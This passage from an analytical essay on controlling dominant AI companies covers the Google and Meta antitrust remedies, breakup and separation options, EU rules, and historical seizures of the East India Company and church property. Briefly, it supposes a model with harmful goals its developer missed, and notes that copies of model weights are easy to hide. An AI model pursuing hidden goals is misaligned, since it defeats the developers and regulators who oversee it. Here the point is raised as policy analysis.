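The rise of AI also widened the order. Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini AI app. It must give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search results and supply them with results while they develop their own technology. The rules last six years, and a technical committee helps enforce them. Mehta found that search companies still needed large amounts of user data despite the arrival of chatbots, so he did not treat AI as a reason to leave Google's data advantage in place.

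### Google's advertising technology

The government's other case against Google concerned the systems that sell advertising space on websites. Publishers use Google's ad server, DFP, to manage their space, and Google's exchange, AdX, to auction it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two by requiring publishers who wanted full access to AdX to use DFP.

The government asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX; publish the code that picks the winning advertisement; and, if those measures failed, sell the rest of DFP, its ad server for publishers. She refused on 2 September 2026 and released her reasons two weeks later, calling structural remedies "neither realistic nor needed". The National Law Review reports that she applied the Microsoft test and found that lawful advantages, including advertisers' demand for Google search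 and acquisitions that regulators had approved, had contributed substantially to Google's position. She called the question "arguably closer" than in the search case, because Google had illegally acquired its advertising monopolies as well as maintaining them.

A forced sale of AdX also faced large practical obstacles. AdX relies on infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations have taken five to eight years. Google could carry out the conduct rules within 15 months. The government had also not found a buyer. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, thinks it unfair to criticize the government for this, because interested companies testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Montoya also reports that Brinkema gave little weight to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another. Brinkema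 wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a forced sale, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in the National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

According to Montoya, Brinkema also saw AI as a possible threat to the kind of web advertising in question and counted this against a sale, while admitting that AI was less advanced in advertising than in search. Montoya thinks Mehta's similar hope that AI would bring competition to search has already proved wrong. Gemini's popularity gives that view some support, since Google has itself become one of the leading AI companies.

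Judge Brinkema ordered Google to stop tying its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server, DFP, together and to let rival ad servers receive bids from AdX on the same terms as DFP. For each advertisement, Google must provide a record of the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winner was chosen. The government's expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will check compliance. The Department of Justice (2026) described the result as "substantial relief". That is a fair description of the conduct rules, but the order does not require Google to sell any of its businesses.

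### Meta and the appeals

The case against Meta ended before any judge applied the Microsoft test. The FTC sued in 2020, arguing that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors to Facebook. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly, because it now competed with YouTube and TikTok. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, explain that he relied heavily on changes since the FTC filed its suit. The most important change was the spread of short videos rather than generative AI. But the ruling could make antitrust suits against AI developers harder to win, because AI markets change even faster.

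Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American enforcers have failed in all three recent attempts to break up a big technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. None of the three results is final. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit will hear the search and Meta appeals in January 2027. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, and the FTC wants its case against Meta revived. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the states want Google barred from paying to be the default search engine.

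In the advertising case, the two sides were still working out the final judgment in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Google plans to appeal against the finding of illegality. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reported that the Justice Department was still considering its options when Brinkema published her reasons. Brinkema sits in Virginia, outside the D.C. Circuit, so the Microsoft ruling did not bind her, but she chose to follow it. An appeal on the remedy would let a different court choose another test.

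Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, calls the judges' refusal to break up Google cowardice. But in an interview in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), he counts the cases as a large victory because, he says, years in court kept Google from attempting disruptive takeovers. This is hard to check, since nobody can observe takeovers that Google never tried. In March 2025, however, with both cases under way, Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion.

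Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, in the same interview, puts more of the blame on the enforcers. He says they focused on proving that Google broke the law and did not recruit enough engineers to answer its claims that separation was nearly impossible. Google advertises Gemini as a tool that transforms programming, so the government could have asked why separating the advertising software would still take so many years. Lynn largely agrees and adds that the change of administration disrupted the government's team.

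Kshirsagar's criticism seems right about feasibility, which mattered a great deal to both judges. But better engineering evidence would not have answered their other objection, that Google owed much of its position to lawful conduct. A government that wants to break up an AI developer would need engineers to work out where to split it and economists to show how much of its lead came from breaking the law.

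### The speed of the courts

The US government filed its advertising case against Google on 24 January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Judge Brinkema refused to order a breakup 43 months later. A leading AI model usually stays in the lead for only months, so a case aimed at one model would almost certainly last longer than that model's lead.

Conduct rules also take time. In late October 2026, six years after the search case began, Mehta said he was "increasingly concerned" about delays in preparing the data sharing he had ordered (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, the committee overseeing the order was still advising him on how AI companies could receive Google's search results. The committee thought Google could supply the results while preventing "grounding", the use of search results to keep an AI model's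 answers accurate (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

The mismatch is smaller when the target lasts longer than a model. Data centres operate for many years, and Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon runs to 2036. A company may also keep its lead through several generations of its own models. A slow antitrust case could still be useful against such lasting positions, but it would do little for a start-up that has just lost access to a model.

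### Where an AI firm could be divided

Separation rules would avoid some of this delay because they apply to a whole industry without requiring a trial over each company's conduct. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman propose borrowing such rules from the regulation of railways, telephones and other networks. A company that controls one layer of the AI industry could then face limits on owning businesses in another.

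A separation rule could bar companies from owning both a cloud computing business and an AI model developer. When chips are scarce, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have a reason to serve their own researchers before the developers who rent from them, much as the Bell System had a reason to favour its own long-distance service. Separate ownership would remove that motive. However, Google designs its chips, data centres and models to work together, and its lawyers could make many of the arguments that helped it avoid having to sell Chrome. A strict rule would also stop developers such as Anthropic from running their own clouds, which would leave them more dependent on Amazon and Google.

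Regulators could also separate models from applications. Vipra and Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), worry that a monopoly in the most capable models could spread to the products that depend on them. A developer that sells its own coding tool has a reason to give rival tools worse service or none, as happened to Windsurf. But a chatbot consists largely of the model and a simple interface, so regulators would have to decide where the model ends and the application begins, and decide again whenever a model gained a new ability. They could easily ban developers from owning coding tools, but it would make no sense to ban a general-purpose model from being good at coding.

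Separating investors from developers, as Sharma proposes, is the simplest division to make, although it would leave the supply contracts in place. The law is also more favourable to it, since the Clayton Act covers purchases of shares. The government would still have to show that the stakes may substantially lessen competition, and the Act exempts shares held purely as an investment. Amazon and Google could claim that exemption for their largely non-voting stakes in Anthropic. A case could also take years, as du Pont did after the government filed it in 1949.

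### Dividing one developer into two

None of those divisions would create a second company at the frontier. A court would have to split a developer itself to do that. Both successors could receive copies of the model weights at almost no cost, so each could offer customers the same model from the first day.

Chips are harder to share. Suppose the original developer has 100,000 chips, uses half to serve customers and half for training, and takes 100 days to train a new model. If each successor gets 50,000 chips and half the customers, it has 25,000 chips left for training and needs about 200 days to train the same model. It could finish in 100 days by training a model with half as much computing, but that model would probably be weaker. It could also rent more chips, but it would be bidding against the other successor, and with less revenue if competition had lowered prices.

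Vipra and Korinek say the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. If a training run costs $10 billion, two companies doing the same work separately spend $20 billion. The extra spending may be worthwhile if it leads to different research and better products, as the Bell breakup seems to have done, but customers or investors have to pay for it.

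Staff would be the hardest part of an AI firm to divide. A court could assign research teams to each successor company, but it could not make people stay, and competitors would try to hire them from the day the judge announced the plan. Only a few people may know how to train the next model, and the current model's weights don't contain that knowledge. If most of those people chose the same successor company, the other would own an excellent model but lack the staff to build its replacement.

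A successful split would still give customers another supplier if one company raised prices or cut them off, and no single board would control all of the original developer's computing power. But the two successors would at first have the same shareholders, as Standard Oil's did, unless the court ordered otherwise. With only two companies, they might also avoid competing on price. Both would depend on the same chip makers and cloud companies as before.

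Breaking up an AI firm would be a poor response to a dangerous AI system. If the model had learned harmful goals that its developer missed, both successor companies would be running copies of it. Each would have to find and correct the fault, and thieves could steal the weights from either. A court more worried about the system than the company would do better to restrict the model's use before letting anyone copy it.

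### Rules that leave ownership alone

Governments can also limit a dominant AI company without dividing it. A non-discrimination duty requires a company to serve all customers, including its competitors, on the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman propose such duties, and Ramzanali and Wheeler want to stop model providers from favoring some of the companies that build on their models over others. Such a rule could have protected Windsurf.

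The exceptions would be difficult to write, because a developer needs to be able to refuse service to someone using its model to attack computers, but could also use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor. Requiring equal prices would not be enough, because a developer could still give its own products faster responses or earlier access to a new model. Brinkema required Google to record the reason for each winning advertisement. Regulators could similarly make developers log refusals, waiting times and release dates, and have an independent monitor look for patterns.

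Such a system needs years of supervision. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, discusses the danger that a judge supervising detailed remedies gradually takes on the role of a regulator. The long queue of requests after the AT&T settlement is a good reason to take that danger seriously. A specialised agency with its own engineers would be better suited to the work than a court.

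The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which the European Commission enforces, places duties on large "gatekeeper" companies without requiring proof that they caused harm. A company generally qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or European sales of at least €7.5 billion a year, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not favour its own services in rankings, and in some cases must let rivals connect to its products. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated offences. For systematic violations, the Commission can order a structural remedy, such as the sale of part of the business.

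The Act covers listed services, including search engines, browsers, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not listed, so the Commission can regulate them only through a listed service, such as a chatbot that might count as a virtual assistant. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to apply the Act's duties to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which would be a more direct way to regulate the companies that AI developers depend on.

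European officials have also been more willing than American judges to consider breakups. In September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for much the same advertising conduct that Brinkema considered. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the Commission believes only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. The two authorities had similar facts before them, so the outcome of these cases depends a good deal on the legal test and who applies it.

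Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also allowed the Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to correct violations, reduce serious risks, or restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to prove that the company is a monopolist, so it could act much faster than in an antitrust case. Losing the European market would hurt any developer, but a withdrawal order would not stop the model from running elsewhere or retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

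### Competition and the pace of AI development

Some of these measures could make AI more dangerous. When several companies have models of similar quality, each loses customers if it delays a release for more testing. A breakup that added another close competitor could increase those losses. In July 2026 senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

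The staff were well placed to know, although their employers would also benefit from a rule that held back rivals. More competitors need not mean faster progress. In the example above, each of the two successors would have half the original company's chips and would take longer to train a new model, but would be under more pressure to release it. The effect of a breakup on safety would depend on whether the slower training or the added pressure had the larger effect, and on whether someone outside the companies could enforce testing.

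The companies could remove some of the pressure by agreeing to slow down together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed such industry-wide cooperation in an essay on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Aware of this, Amodei asked the US government to mediate the discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

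OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Trump administration rejected the idea and that the president called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". His quoted remark does not discuss antitrust law, but it leaves little hope of an exemption from his administration.

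Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action in California against the four companies that make them. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They object to competitors deciding privately whether to slow down, and their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if that happens. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

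The plaintiffs have a strong precedent against the safety argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The plaintiffs have a weaker case that an agreement exists. Executives who publicly praise the same essay may simply share an opinion, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies made a commitment to one another.

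Government supervision could answer part of the plaintiffs' objection, since officials could attend the talks and keep companies from discussing prices or customers. Amodei's waiver might not be enough to protect companies that join such talks. The Justice Department can already tell a business in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not prevent customers from suing. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting companies that carry out a voluntary agreement approved and monitored by the government use that approval as a defence in antitrust suits. However, Congress wrote the law largely to increase the supply of goods needed for national defence, so it is an awkward fit for an agreement to slow down. A new statute would give the companies firmer protection, and could limit it to specific safety measures and require public records of their agreements.

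## How states seized companies and church property

Governments have sometimes seized an organization's assets, whereas a court that breaks up a company leaves its assets in private hands. Two of the largest organizations to lose property this way were the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and the Catholic Church, which owned land all over Europe. The British Parliament took 85 years to remove the Company from power, while Henry VIII closed every monastery in England and Wales within four years.

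### The Company's army and its friends in Parliament

The East India Company began in 1600 as a London trading company with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. In 1765 it gained control of the finances of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, and soon governed them. The historian William Dalrymple wrote in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026, reprinted as DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*, that by 1803 the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It also minted coins, ran courts and negotiated treaties from a London office that had as few as 35 staff for much of the 18th century. NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, a Hindi report on the essay, puts the army at about 260,000 at its peak.

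Dalrymple writes that around 40% of members of Parliament owned Company shares and that about one in 20 sat on its board. The second figure can't be right for any single date, because a twentieth of the 558 members of the House of Commons is about 28 and the board had 24 seats. NDTV says that in the 1770s only about a quarter of the Commons either held stock or took Company pay. By either account, many members would have lost money from a bill that cut the Company's profits.

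For a long time nobody proposed such a bill. Bowen, a historian of the Company, finds that before 1772 or 1773 few members of Parliament would have accepted that they had any role in British policy in India. They treated it as the Company's own business until the Company ran out of money.

### The loan of 1773

A famine, which the Company's negligence made worse, had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, and the Company's share price had collapsed. In June 1772 a Scottish banker who had speculated heavily in Company stock disappeared, leaving debts of £550,000. The bank failures that followed started a financial crisis across Britain and Europe, and by autumn the directors were asking for a bailout. *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes Dalrymple's account of these events. He compares the Company to a bank that is too big to fail, because its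 stock was a pillar of British public credit.

Lord North, the prime minister, argued that the Crown would govern the East India Company's territory better than directors "incapable of governing it", according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. He still left the territory with the directors, but he attached conditions to a government loan. According to Ilbert's *Government of India* (1922), the government lent the Company £1.4 million at 4% interest, capped its dividend at 6% until it repaid the loan, and made it send its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

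In the Regulating Act of the same year, Parliament named the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and his four councillors. Within 14 days of receiving letters from India, the directors had to pass those about revenue to the Treasury and those about civil and military affairs to a minister. The Crown would appoint judges to sit in Calcutta, and officials could no longer take presents from Indian rulers.

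The Act worked badly. Hastings had one vote in a council that decided by majority, and three of his four colleagues usually opposed him, so he could not carry his own policies until deaths on the council let him win with a casting vote. Parliament had also avoided defining the extent of the Crown's authority over the new territory. In the early 1780s the House of Commons called for Hastings's recall and the directors agreed, but the Company's shareholders overruled them and kept him. This was probably the closest the Company came to dominance in the strict sense, since its shareholders could ignore a vote of the Commons.

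The rescue also caused trouble in America. To help the Company earn back the money, Parliament let it ship its unsold tea directly to the colonies, undercutting local merchants, and in December 1773 men in Boston threw tea into the harbour. The government had certainly begun to make policy for a whole empire around one company's stock of tea. Dalrymple goes further and says the law lost Britain 13 colonies, which gives too much weight to one grievance.

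### The Board of Control

In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed to replace the East India Company's directors and shareholders' meeting with seven commissioners named by Parliament, who would have controlled every appointment in India. The bill passed the Commons easily, but opponents said it would hand the wealth and jobs of India to Fox and his party, and King George III had it stopped in the House of Lords. One of those opponents, Edward Thurlow, disliked corporate power but disliked the idea of Fox inheriting it even more. Dalrymple quotes him complaining five years later, when he presided over the trial of Warren Hastings, that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned".

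William Pitt, whose government replaced Fox's, got nearly the same control while leaving the Company's structure in place. His Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal appointees, who could see all the Company's papers. The Board could approve, rewrite or reject the directors' draft orders to India on government, war or revenue, and could send its own order if the directors delayed. The shareholders lost the power to reverse anything the Board had approved, so they could no longer protect a man like Hastings. The directors kept the right to make most appointments, the power Fox's enemies had most feared giving to ministers.

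A dispute over troops in 1788 probably mattered more to the British state's control of the East India Company than the trial of Warren Hastings, which opened that February. The Board of Control sent four royal regiments to India and charged them to Indian revenues, over the directors' objections. Parliament backed the Board but limited the number of troops it could charge for. Dalrymple treats the opening of the trial as the moment when the state finally took on the Company, but the Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, and the lasting legal controls dated from 1784.

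### The renewal dates

After 1784 the Company's position depended on a series of Acts that each ran for a fixed term, usually 20 years. Parliament could have changed the law at any time, and in 1773 and 1784 it did so without waiting for a renewal. The expiry dates still mattered, because a powerful company normally benefits when legislators are too busy or divided to act, but one whose charter is about to expire needs them to renew it.

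Charter renewal gave Parliament a chance to curb the East India Company but did not force it to act, and in 1793 Parliament largely wasted that chance. War with France had just begun, India's finances looked tolerable, and Pitt's closest ally ran the Board of Control. The Company kept its trading monopoly for another 20 years. In return, it promised the Treasury £500,000 a year from any surplus, but it never had a surplus.

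Parliament made much better use of the next renewal date. Conquests had put the Company back in financial trouble, and a Commons committee investigated it for about four years from 1808. Napoleon had closed Europe's ports to British merchants, who demanded access to Asia's. At the end of 1811 the minister in charge told the directors that he could recommend renewal on the old terms only if they let private traders in.

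The Company replied that it could not govern India without its trading profits. This was hard to check because its accounts mixed those profits with taxes, so nobody could tell whether the trade made money. The Act of 1813 opened most of the India trade to all British subjects but let the Company keep its monopoly of tea and of trade with China. The Act also required the Company to keep separate commercial and territorial accounts, and asserted the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's lands.

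In 1833 Parliament also took away the tea and China monopolies and ordered the Company to close its commercial business. From then on the Company only governed, holding its territory in trust for the Crown. The terms were good for shareholders, who were to receive 10.5% a year on their stock, or £630,000, out of Indian taxes. Parliament could end the payments only by buying them out at £200 for every £100 of stock.

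The last renewal, in 1853, had no fixed term and let the Company govern until Parliament decided otherwise. The Crown now chose six of its 18 directors, and Parliament replaced the directors' power over civil service appointments with competitive examination. By then ministers could direct the Company's policy and the Crown owned its territory, which left the Company with mainly an administration and an army.

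### The rebellion and the end of the Company

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled at Meerut, and the rising spread across northern India. British forces crushed it, with huge loss of life on both sides. The rebellion persuaded Parliament to take the final step of transferring India to the Crown. Lord Palmerston introduced a bill to do this in February 1858, and although his government soon fell, its successor passed a similar measure, which received royal assent on 2 August 1858, according to The Tribune's *This Day in History (August 2)*.

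The transfer was fast because little had to change. The Crown took the Company's property, army and navy. The London staff of the Company and the Board of Control became the staff of a new minister, the Secretary of State for India. The Company's directors elected seven of the first 15 members of his council. Nobody in the Company tried to use its army against Britain, but many of its European soldiers objected to the transfer. They said Parliament had no right to hand them to a new employer and demanded a bonus for re-enlisting. The government offered them their discharge instead.

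The Company survived as little more than a group of shareholders owed a dividend. Parliament passed an Act in 1873 to buy them out, and the Company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874.

### Dalrymple's argument

According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. He thinks governments still have the means to dismantle entrenched companies but lack the political nerve to use them. He sees today's technology companies heading the same way as the East India Company. The biggest spent $36 million on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2025, and the US Army has made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit.

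He is right that a legislature beat the most powerful company of its age, but nerve was only part of the reason. The Company also needed a charter from Parliament, repeatedly needed money, and sometimes needed royal troops. Ilbert thinks any chartered company that governs territory on a large scale soon forces its government to take financial responsibility for it, and then to take control. The Company asked for a loan seven years after winning the revenues of Bengal. A government would have fewer chances to intervene in a company with steady profits and no charter to renew.

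The Company's army was also less useful than its size suggests. It could threaten Indian princes, but it had no practical way to threaten the House of Commons, because it was thousands of miles from London and its officers were British subjects with families and property at home.

A bigger problem with treating 1858 as a victory over excessive power is that the power survived. *The Cambridge History Of India* describes how the queen's government took the Company's place and rapidly tightened its control from London. The same soldiers, tax collectors and judges mostly carried on. Dalrymple himself notes that narcotics brought in roughly a sixth of British India's revenue by the 1860s, when the Crown was already in charge. Queen Victoria did promise her Indian subjects equal treatment before the law and an end to interference in their religion, so the change had some value for them. But they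 had no more say over who ruled them than before, and it took independence movements and another 89 years to end British rule.

Parliament therefore displaced the Company without reducing the power the Company had held. The same could happen with an AI developer. While a company and a government are separate, each can expose or obstruct the other. If the government takes over the company, it adds the company's systems to its own police, courts and army, and one possible check on it is gone. Fox's opponents in 1783 had partisan motives, but they sensibly asked who would control India after the directors.

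### The arrest of the Templars

Kings had fewer scruples about seizing the Church's property than Parliament had about seizing the Company's. The Knights Templar, a religious order of soldiers, had grown rich from gifts of land and banking. They answered only to the pope. Philip IV of France, who was short of money, kept much of his treasury in their Paris headquarters.

On 14 September 1307 Philip sent sealed orders to his officials across France. They opened the orders and acted on them at dawn on 13 October, arresting almost every Templar in the kingdom on charges of heresy and making inventories of the order's property. Because the plan had stayed secret for a month, the Templars had no chance to move their valuables or organise a defence. Royal torturers soon obtained confessions.

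King Philip of France found it easier to seize the Templars' property than to keep it. When Pope Clement V dissolved the order in 1312, he gave most of its lands to a rival order, the Knights Hospitaller. Philip had already collected the income for five years, and the Hospitallers had to pay the French crown 200,000 livres that he said the Templars owed him, but they got the estates. In Portugal, the king wanted to keep the organisation, so he arranged for a new order to receive the Templars' lands. Many former Templars joined it, and the organisation in effect continued under a new name.

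### The English monasteries

Henry VIII had a great advantage over Philip, because he had broken with Rome by 1534 and no pope could decide what happened to church property. England and Wales had between 800 and 900 religious houses. Historians often say they held about a quarter of the country's land, though estimates vary.

In 1534 Parliament gave Henry VIII a tenth of the Church's income every year, and he needed to know how much that was. In 1535 commissioners, many of them local landowners, went from parish to parish recording what every monastery, church and bishop earned. They finished most of the work within the year, which gave the government a record of what the monasteries owned. Henry's minister Thomas Cromwell also sent inspectors to the monasteries to collect evidence of misconduct, which the government could use to justify taking their property.

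The Act of 1536 used the first list to dissolve monasteries with an income below £200 a year. More than 300 houses were below that limit, although Henry let several dozen stay open, often for a fee. Parliament said that small houses were corrupt and praised the large ones, so the richest abbots, some of whom sat in the House of Lords, had a reason not to object. That autumn, tens of thousands of people in the north of England rose in revolt, partly to defend the monasteries. Henry promised them concessions, and after they went home he executed their leaders.

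Royal agents then persuaded or frightened the abbots of the large houses, one after another, into signing their monasteries over to the king. Monks who cooperated generally received pensions. In 1539 the government hanged the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester, who had not cooperated. Parliament passed a second Act that year to confirm the king's title to everything the abbots had surrendered or might surrender later. The last monastery closed in the spring of 1540.

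Dividing the opposition this way would be harder in an industry with a few large firms. Henry could deal with several hundred separate religious houses, each with its own head, and those he had not yet reached could hope he would stop.

### The Reformation as competition

The Catholic Church lost much more in the Reformation than its English monasteries. It had been almost the only supplier of religion in western Europe for centuries, but in the 16th century Protestant churches took over roughly half of Germany, all of Scandinavia and much other territory.

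*An Economic Analysis of the Protestant Reformation* (Ekelund, Hébert and Tollison, 2002) treats the Reformation as the entry of a rival firm into a monopolised market. The Church sold people assurance about the afterlife. Like other monopolists, it charged customers according to what they could pay, for instance through fees for marriage exemptions and indulgences, which promised to shorten the punishment for sins. It excluded competitors by prosecuting heretics. The economists argue that by 1517, when Martin Luther protested, the Church was charging some customers so much that they were ready to leave for a cheaper supplier. Luther taught that faith was enough for salvation, so his followers no longer had to pay for much of what the Church sold.

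The Church had burned some of the earlier rebels who taught similar ideas. Ekelund and his colleagues suggest that Protestants succeeded mainly in places where fortunes were changing hands. In a settled feudal society the Church knew who was rich and could charge accordingly, but this was harder in growing towns with new wealth. Ekelund and his colleagues test the idea using urban growth and whether a region's eldest sons inherited everything, a custom that keeps wealth in the same families. Regions with that custom tended to remain Catholic.

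The paper calls these tests informal, and they involve few cases. England doesn't fit the pattern well, since eldest sons generally inherited land there and the country still became Protestant, because its king decided it would. Rulers probably mattered at least as much as customers. Luther survived because the ruler of Saxony protected him, and many Germans changed religion because their prince had.

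*Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018), by Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, explains why a prince would seize church property. A ruler needs his subjects to believe that he has a right to rule. The medieval Church persuaded them of this, and in exchange he left it in control of its lands, taxes and courts. Once Protestant clergy offered the same service, he could ask for a better deal. They were willing to bless a prince who closed the monasteries and kept the proceeds, and Catholic clergy had to offer concessions to stop him from switching. Competition made seizure easier because the ruler no longer depended on the church whose property he wanted to take.

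### Where the money and the graduates went

Cantoni and his colleagues studied Germany after the Reformation, using records of individual monasteries, university graduates and major buildings. Secular rulers took over a great deal of monastic wealth, especially in Protestant regions. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took administrative and other secular jobs instead of entering the Church, and students moved from theology towards law. New construction shifted from churches to palaces and government buildings. They found no sign that earlier economic or cultural differences explained the shift.

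The palaces suggest that, as in India, the power and money taken from a dominant organisation went largely to the state, which used them to grow. The lawyers had a longer-lasting effect, because a prince with trained officials no longer needed priests to keep his records and run his government.

Henry VIII needed money for wars, and by his death in 1547 he had sold or given away about two-thirds of England's monastic land. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) uses the 1535 survey to measure how much monastic income came from each parish, then compares the parishes three centuries later. Those where monasteries had earned more had more textile mills, more people working outside farming, more landed gentry and more inventors with agricultural patents. Their landowners were also more likely to have enclosed the fields.

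The paper's explanation is that old inheritance arrangements and customary tenancies made most English land hard to sell or reorganise, while monastic land went on the market all at once, to buyers who could farm for profit and invest. The monks may have owned places better suited to industry anyway, and statistical controls for soil and location can only partly rule that out. The result is still better evidence for selling seized assets to many owners than anything in the history of British India, where one owner replaced another. But the effect took a very long time to appear, and some of the harm fell on tenants who lost their common fields.

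### Why seizure worked, and where it did not

Land was well suited to seizure. Many monasteries hid their silver, but they could not hide their farms or move them abroad, and the farms kept producing rent whoever owned them. Henry VIII created a new department, the Court of Augmentations, whose officials needed no religious training to collect the monks' rents. He did need clergy for the parishes, but most parish priests accepted him as head of the Church and stayed in their posts. The East India Company's staff in India similarly stayed on under the Crown in 1858.

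The buyers then made the seizure permanent. Henry's Catholic daughter Mary became queen in 1553 and wanted to return England to Rome. Parliament agreed only after the pope's representative promised that buyers of monastic land could keep it. Many of those buyers sat in Parliament, and some were devout Catholics. In barely 15 years, the sales had created a group of owners too powerful for even a hostile queen to challenge.

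The Church kept its position in Spain, Italy and France, chiefly because rulers there could get what they wanted without breaking from Rome. In 1516 the pope gave the French king the right to choose France's bishops and most of its abbots, which let him reward his supporters with church incomes. Spain's monarchs had similar rights, a share of church taxes, and an Inquisition that kept Protestants out. In Italy the pope was himself a territorial ruler, and many leading families had relatives in well-paid church posts. The Church also became more competitive by opening new schools and training its priests better.

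Such bargains lasted only as long as both sides needed them. When France's revolutionary government faced bankruptcy in 1789, it took the Church's land and began selling it. A dominant AI company could protect itself with a similar bargain by giving a government cheap access to its models, but that protection would depend on the government's continued good will and finances.

### Data centres, model weights and expert staff

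Data centres are the AI industry's closest equivalent to monastic land. They cannot move, and a government could list the large ones fairly quickly from planning records and electricity connections. Other companies employ people who know how to run them. A government could sell or lease their capacity to universities and smaller developers, who would then have a reason to oppose giving it back.

Data centres are still less worth seizing than farms. Owners who had warning could take some of the chips away by lorry. The chips also become outdated within several years, while a field can bring in rent for centuries, so whoever seized a data centre would need a continuing supply of new chips to keep it near the frontier. A government can also seize only the data centres on its own territory, and the large AI companies use data centres in many countries.

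Model weights fail the first test completely. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could send abroad in under half an hour. An inventory would rely on the company's honesty, and so would a court order to delete the weights. Philip's sealed orders are a better guide than Henry's survey, because a year of visits by commissioners would give anyone plenty of time to hide a copy.

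How much this matters depends on the purpose of the seizure. A government that wants to use a model needs only one copy, which will work as well for it as for the company, but to stop others from using the model it must find every copy or control enough of the chips that could run them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so seizing a company's largest data centres would do more to prevent the next model than to shut down a hidden copy of the current one.

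Officials could quickly identify a developer's key researchers, but the researchers could resign, as they could after a breakup, and few governments employ people who could replace them. The monks' departure hardly affected the rents from their farms. AI researchers are more like the Company's administrators in 1858, whom the Crown kept because it could not have governed India without them. A government could likewise keep a developer's staff, pay and research teams as they were and change only who gave the orders. It would then have a working laboratory, but the power that made the company worth seizing would still be concentrated in one place.

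## Government orders and public ownership of AI firms

A government can control an AI company without seizing anything. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and that evening the company withdrew its two newest models worldwide. Governments have also blacklisted a developer, blocked a technology company's stock market listing and asked companies for voluntary promises. One US senator wants the public to own half of the biggest AI firms.

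### The Fable 5 order

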